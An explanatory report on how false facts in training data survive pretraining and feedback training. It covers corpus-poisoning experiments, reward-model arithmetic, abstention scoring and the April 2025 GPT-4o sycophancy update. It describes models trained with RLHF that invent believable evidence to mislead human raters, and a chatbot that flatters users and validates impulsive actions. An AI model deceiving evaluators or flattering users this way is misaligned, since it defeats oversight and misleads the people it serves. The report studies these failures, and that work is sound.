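Tian and Rizoiu trained the same model separately on these posts, on corrected versions of them and on neutral text, three times each. They identify the model as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters in the appendix but as Qwen3.5 in the main text. The false passages made up 1.76 percent of the training text. The researchers then gave each trained model 12 prompts, such as a request for a short news brief about the fires.

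Of the 36 answers generated after training on the false posts, 15 contained a claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. The three runs with false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers, so the true rate is quite uncertain. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to prompts that did not mention arson.

Only 7 of the 15 answers repeated the number 183. Others repeated the inherited error about the arrests but gave the number as 13, 18 or 133, which the model seems to have made up. A developer who searched the model's output for "183" would miss more than half of the false answers.

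After training on the corrected posts, half of the model's answers gave a wrong number of people charged, often 14. The model was wrong about as often after training on the false posts.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the number and the legal wording separately. Each row of the table covers 12 answers from three runs.

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers with the number 183 |
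|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people, arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people, charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people, arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

So the model learned the false story from the wording, even when the number was right. A filter that checked only the numbers in a corpus would keep the passages in the second row.

Tian and Rizoiu also asked how many people faced charges and checked whether each reply was above 50 or above 100, as someone deciding how to respond might. As training continued, replies of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but the number of checks with the wrong result rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Most of the early replies of 183 had become 133, which is still far too high. The posts account for only some of the errors, because the model trained on neutral text also got 68 of the 96 checks wrong.

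Correct information in the prompt helped a good deal. When the prompt explained the legal categories, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on false posts said there had been arson arrests, although three still gave the wrong number of charges.

### Retraining on the true capitals

A better prompt leaves the model unchanged, so Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair models with more training. After further training on text that did not mention the affected countries, the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements restored the direct answers, but in one experiment it ruined the models' performance in the game.

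In that experiment, false statements replaced all the true ones, with capitals swapped among the 11 countries in each run. After retraining on the true statements, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. But in the game, they were right 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Clean models with the same extra training were right 88.4 percent of the time.

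Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores a factual answer but not the decisions built on it. Their appendix suggests instead that the correction itself damaged those decisions. Before it, the same altered models had been right in 81.1 to 93.5 percent of games, so the false training had left most of their decisions intact. The corrected models chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct, and they did badly even on questions where it makes no difference which of the two capitals a model believes in. They seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question, not kept a hidden belief in the false capitals.

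It is not clear why this did not happen to the clean models. The true statements taught them almost nothing new, so the extra training may have changed them very little, whereas the altered models had to reverse what they had learned.

The damage was much smaller when the false statements appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. In that case, correction lowered the altered models' game accuracy from 88.8 to 82.7 percent, and they did not consistently do worse than corrected clean models. A web corpus usually resembles this case because it seldom lacks the true version of a well-known fact.

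The evidence for the collapse in the game also comes from a single model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and three runs with different countries. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test nine combinations of model and subject, including atomic numbers and postal abbreviations. In six, the models played too badly to continue even before any false training. In two others, at least one clean model also fell below the required score after the extra training.

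## Can feedback after pretraining correct what the corpus taught?

Retraining on true statements helps only if somebody knows which statements are false. A model would still generate false statements if a developer corrected every error in the corpus before pretraining.

### Errors that a perfect corpus would leave

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often pretrained models give false answers about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A corpus may give Einstein's birthday thousands of times and another person's only once, perhaps in an obituary. Under this bound, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, a pretrained model should give false answers to at least about 20 percent of birthday questions.

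This doesn't mean that the model gets the birthdays it saw once wrong, since it could memorize those. The facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many facts are missing:

1. Suppose a corpus states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these statements are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it.
2. By an estimate that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, the next birthday statement from the same kind of text then has about a 20 percent chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus.
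3. The model has no way to work out that person's birthday, so a guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.
4. It could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but pretraining teaches it to write that only about as often as the corpus does.

The exact bound is a little weaker than 20 percent. With s for the share of statements whose fact appears once, m for the number of possible wrong answers, N for the number of statements and δ for the model's departure from calibration, the error rate is, with at least 99 percent probability, no lower than

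s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 0.2 and δ is zero, the bound is 7.7 percent for a million statements and 18 percent for 100 million. The bound also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the corpus mentions them. If they ask mostly about famous people, the model will do better.

Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never make anything up, although it would be a poor model of ordinary text. Post-training can teach a chatbot to withhold guesses in a similar way. That requires only a rough estimate of its own uncertainty, whereas correcting an error it learned from the corpus requires someone to supply the right answer.

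### What raters reward

When reinforcement learning uses feedback from people, the scores usually come from a *reward model*, which learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. If r is the score it gives an answer, its loss for each comparison is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose raters compare a confident false answer, "The Casio F-91W came out in 1991," with a hedged true one, "I think it was 1989, but I'm not certain." They choose the false one 60 percent of the time. With d for the false answer's score minus the true one's, the average loss is

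−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln σ(−d).

If 60% of raters prefer one of two answers, the reward model's expected loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model has learned the raters' majority view, much as a pretrained model learns the majority version in its corpus.

The chatbot then trains on these scores. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the usual goal, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL distance from the original model. The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. For two answers to one question, the best solution is

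ln(p_true / p_false) after training = ln(p_true / p_false) before training + (r_true − r_false)/β.

If the original model gave the hedged true answer 80 percent of the time, a reward gap of 0.41 in favor of the false one has these effects:

| β | Probability of the true answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 6% |

With a small β, a mild preference among raters for a false answer can nearly eliminate the true one. Real training rarely reaches this ideal solution, and it adjusts the model on many questions at once, so the table shows only a tendency.

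The left side of the formula is the log ratio that Churina and colleagues use to measure belief, so feedback changes a model's belief about a question, in this report's sense, if it scores the true and false versions differently. If raters saw two equally confident answers, "1989" and "1991", and didn't know the year, they would choose at random. The reward gap would be zero, and the inherited error would remain as strong as before.

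Raters can correct an error they recognize. If nine in ten prefer the true answer, the reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, in its favor. With β at 1, a model that gave the true answer 20 percent of the time would then give it 69 percent of the time. This fits the evidence cited by Kalai and colleagues that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Feedback should work less well for misconceptions that most raters share, and Community Notes has the same weakness.

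### More convincing, but not more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's answers better or only more persuasive. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with the story in front of them had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

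| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | Wrong outputs people accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of these cases. On the story questions, the model had already invented evidence before this training, some of it nonsensical. Afterwards it invented more believable evidence, including statistics. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model was right more often and misled people far less.

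However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the study's code. During training, it cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could hardly reward correct answers, and training rewarded little except persuasive arguments.

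Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluation. The programming result is therefore still unresolved, although the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

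The effect sizes in the 2024 paper are therefore an unreliable guide to normal training. But the flawed experiment does resemble one ordinary situation, because a rater who compares two answers about an old watch without looking anything up is in much the same position as a reward model that hasn't seen the story. For obscure facts, feedback may well favor whichever answer sounds better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

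Rewarding approval has also gone wrong in a commercial model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

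OpenAI released the update after it did well in automatic tests and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

OpenAI restored the earlier version and promised to add sycophancy tests, offer some updates to volunteers first, and block a release over problems such as hallucination or deception even when user tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to stop releases.

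OpenAI did not report whether the update made factual errors more common, so the case is only indirect evidence of how feedback affects accuracy. Someone who believes that the Casio watch came out in 1991 will probably give a higher rating to an answer that repeats that date than to one that corrects it. If so, training on thumbs-up ratings would reinforce an error that users had already learned from the web.

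### Checking an answer claim by claim

A developer can also have a program check the facts. In FActScore, an early example from 2023, a language model splits a long answer into short claims, a search program finds documents about each one, and a model decides whether the documents support it. The answer's *precision* is the share of its claims that the documents support.

Precision alone makes a poor reward because, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, an answer with one correct claim scores the same as one with 50 correct claims and is much easier to produce. Earlier studies that trained for precision often produced shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well can lead a model to add correct but irrelevant facts. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one of the team's early models replied that he was an immigration attorney and then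 listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They therefore combined three terms. With T for the number of claims in an answer and F for the number that pass, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

B is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on overall quality. The next table leaves out the quality term and sets λ to 0.1 for illustration.

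| Answer | Precision | Reward without the quality term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, correct | 100% | 0.57 |
| 10 claims, all correct | 100% | 1.15 |
| 50 claims, 45 correct | 90% | 1.27 |

With these weights, the answer with five false claims scores higher than the one with ten true claims and no false ones. A larger λ would make the model more informative but also more likely to make errors.

On average across six sets of questions, this training lowered the share of claims that failed the check by 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported facts in the answers by 23 percent. A language model judged the answers at least as helpful as before. Other training had probably created part of the problem, since two reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested had failure rates 10 and 13 points higher than comparable non-reasoning models.

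The gains are large, but the researchers measured them in nearly the same way they rewarded the model. They trained with a fast version of a checker called VeriScore and tested with the original. This guards against quirks of the fast version, but not against errors that both versions miss. The helpfulness result has a similar weakness, because a language model's quality judgment was also part of the reward.

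*Only Say What You Know* compares its own method with a reward like this one and with a simpler reward that gives each answer one of two scores. If the higher score requires every claim to pass, long answers are less likely to get it. When each claim has an independent 98 percent chance of being right, an answer with ten claims passes 82 percent of the time, and one with 50 claims passes only 36 percent of the time. A model can then improve its score by leaving out doubtful details, some of which are correct.

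Searching the web for every claim is slow, so *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that needs no searches during training. It scores how much of a prepared list of facts an answer covers and uses a second model to estimate whether the answer's claims are true. The reward starts from verified facts that the original model could already express, so it should help the model state more of what it has learned and invent less. But it does little to correct facts that the original model learned wrong.

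### When Wikipedia is the answer key

Fact checking works well against guesses, because an invented birthday will rarely match the date in a reference work. But an error learned from the corpus may match the reference work exactly. While Wikipedia gave 1991 as the release year of the Casio watch, a checker that relied on Wikipedia would have rewarded a model for saying 1991 and penalized it for saying 1989. The false date would have had the higher reward in the formula above, so training would have reinforced the error.

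Suppose answers are graded against Wikipedia, and Wikipedia is wrong about 3 facts in a set of 100. A model that has learned all 100 from Wikipedia gets a perfect score, and a model that knows the truth about all of them gets 97. Training the second model further on this score would teach it the three errors and raise its measured accuracy. If two articles contradict each other, the reward depends on which one the search returns.

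An answer key counts as ground truth only if it is independent of the data it checks. Wikipedia is independent of a model's guesses, but not of a corpus that contains Wikipedia and thousands of pages that copy it. Searching more widely only partly solves this problem. VeriScore uses Google, but a search for Joe Streater's role in the Boston College scandal could have returned the Associated Press story and its many reprints. The season rosters Ben Koo used to settle the question would have been a better key.

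Independent checks are much easier to get in mathematics and programming, where another program can recalculate a result or run the code. If a model has learned a false rule for multiplying out brackets, every answer that follows the rule fails the check, however often the rule appears in the corpus. Chen and colleagues note that long factual answers have no comparably reliable test.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

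The third kind of feedback scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that models keep guessing because developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

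*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of earlier work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it answered nearly all of them, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

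Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint lists it as 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

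| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues tried this scoring on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them. The researchers then had each model answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this appeared to make the models worse because it removed some correct answers along with the errors. When the question stated a penalty, the same method raised all four models' scores.

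This test used finished models, so it doesn't measure the effect of training a model on such scores. It does show that the models were overconfident, and that asking twice is an easy way to catch some of their guesses.

However, asking a model the same question twice does not catch errors it inherited from its corpus. Suppose the model gives each answer as often as it appears in the corpus, and each response is independent of the last. The check then gives the following results for the atomic number of gold and for an unknown birthday.

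| What the corpus contains | Accuracy of a single answer | Chance of abstaining | Accuracy when the two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 true statements, 2 false | 80% | 32% | 94% |
| 2 true statements, 8 false | 20% | 32% | 6% |
| Nothing about this birthday | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.3% |

The check removes nearly all the guessed birthdays. But when most of the corpus is wrong, it makes the remaining answers worse, because the model gives the false version most consistently.

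A confidence threshold has the same weakness, because a model's confidence reflects how far the corpus agrees, which may have little to do with the facts. A model that learned 78 from eight passages in ten has 80 percent confidence in that answer. With a penalty of 3 points, the expected score for answering is 0.2, so the model answers and loses 3 points because 78 is wrong. A threshold of 0.9 would make it abstain, but not if 19 passages in 20 had 78.

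Training a model to abstain may also leave the relative probabilities of its answers unchanged. Suppose a model gives 80 percent probability to the answer 78 and 20 percent to 79. Training then moves 90 percent of the probability to "I don't know", leaving 8 percent for 78 and 2 percent for 79. The log ratio of 79 to 78 is still −1.39, and a user who insists on a number will probably get 78.

If a developer trains on these scores with a correct answer key, an answer of 79 earns one point and an answer of 78 loses three. That gap pushes the model toward 79, but the correction comes from the answer key. The option to abstain only keeps the model from guessing until it learns the right answer.

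### Questions that training does not cover

All three kinds of feedback work on particular questions, and a developer can cover only a limited number. Chen and colleagues used about 7,000 prompts, far fewer than the facts in a web corpus. Their model still did better on other sets of questions, so it had learned something general, perhaps to leave out low-confidence claims. It can't have learned the correct release year of a watch that never came up in this training. Most of the improvement on new subjects therefore probably comes from changes in which claims the model outputs, and the information it stores about those subjects may have changed little.

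Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that training a model on new information during post-training can at first reduce made-up answers but later increase them.

Even on a question that training covered, a corrected answer is weak evidence that the model's belief has changed. After Tian and Rizoiu retrained their models on the true capitals, the models named the right cities but failed at a game that depended on them. A test of factuality training would have to include decisions that depend on the corrected facts, as well as the log ratio between the probabilities of the true and false versions. But studies of fact-checking rewards mostly score the text of the answers.

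Reading a model's internal state has not settled the question either. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had almost perfectly detected bad behavior deliberately planted in another model, but it did little better than guessing on their own feedback-trained model. The probe may have been too weak, or the model may have had no better answer to hide. A model that has learned an error from its corpus may likewise have nothing inside it that marks the error as false.
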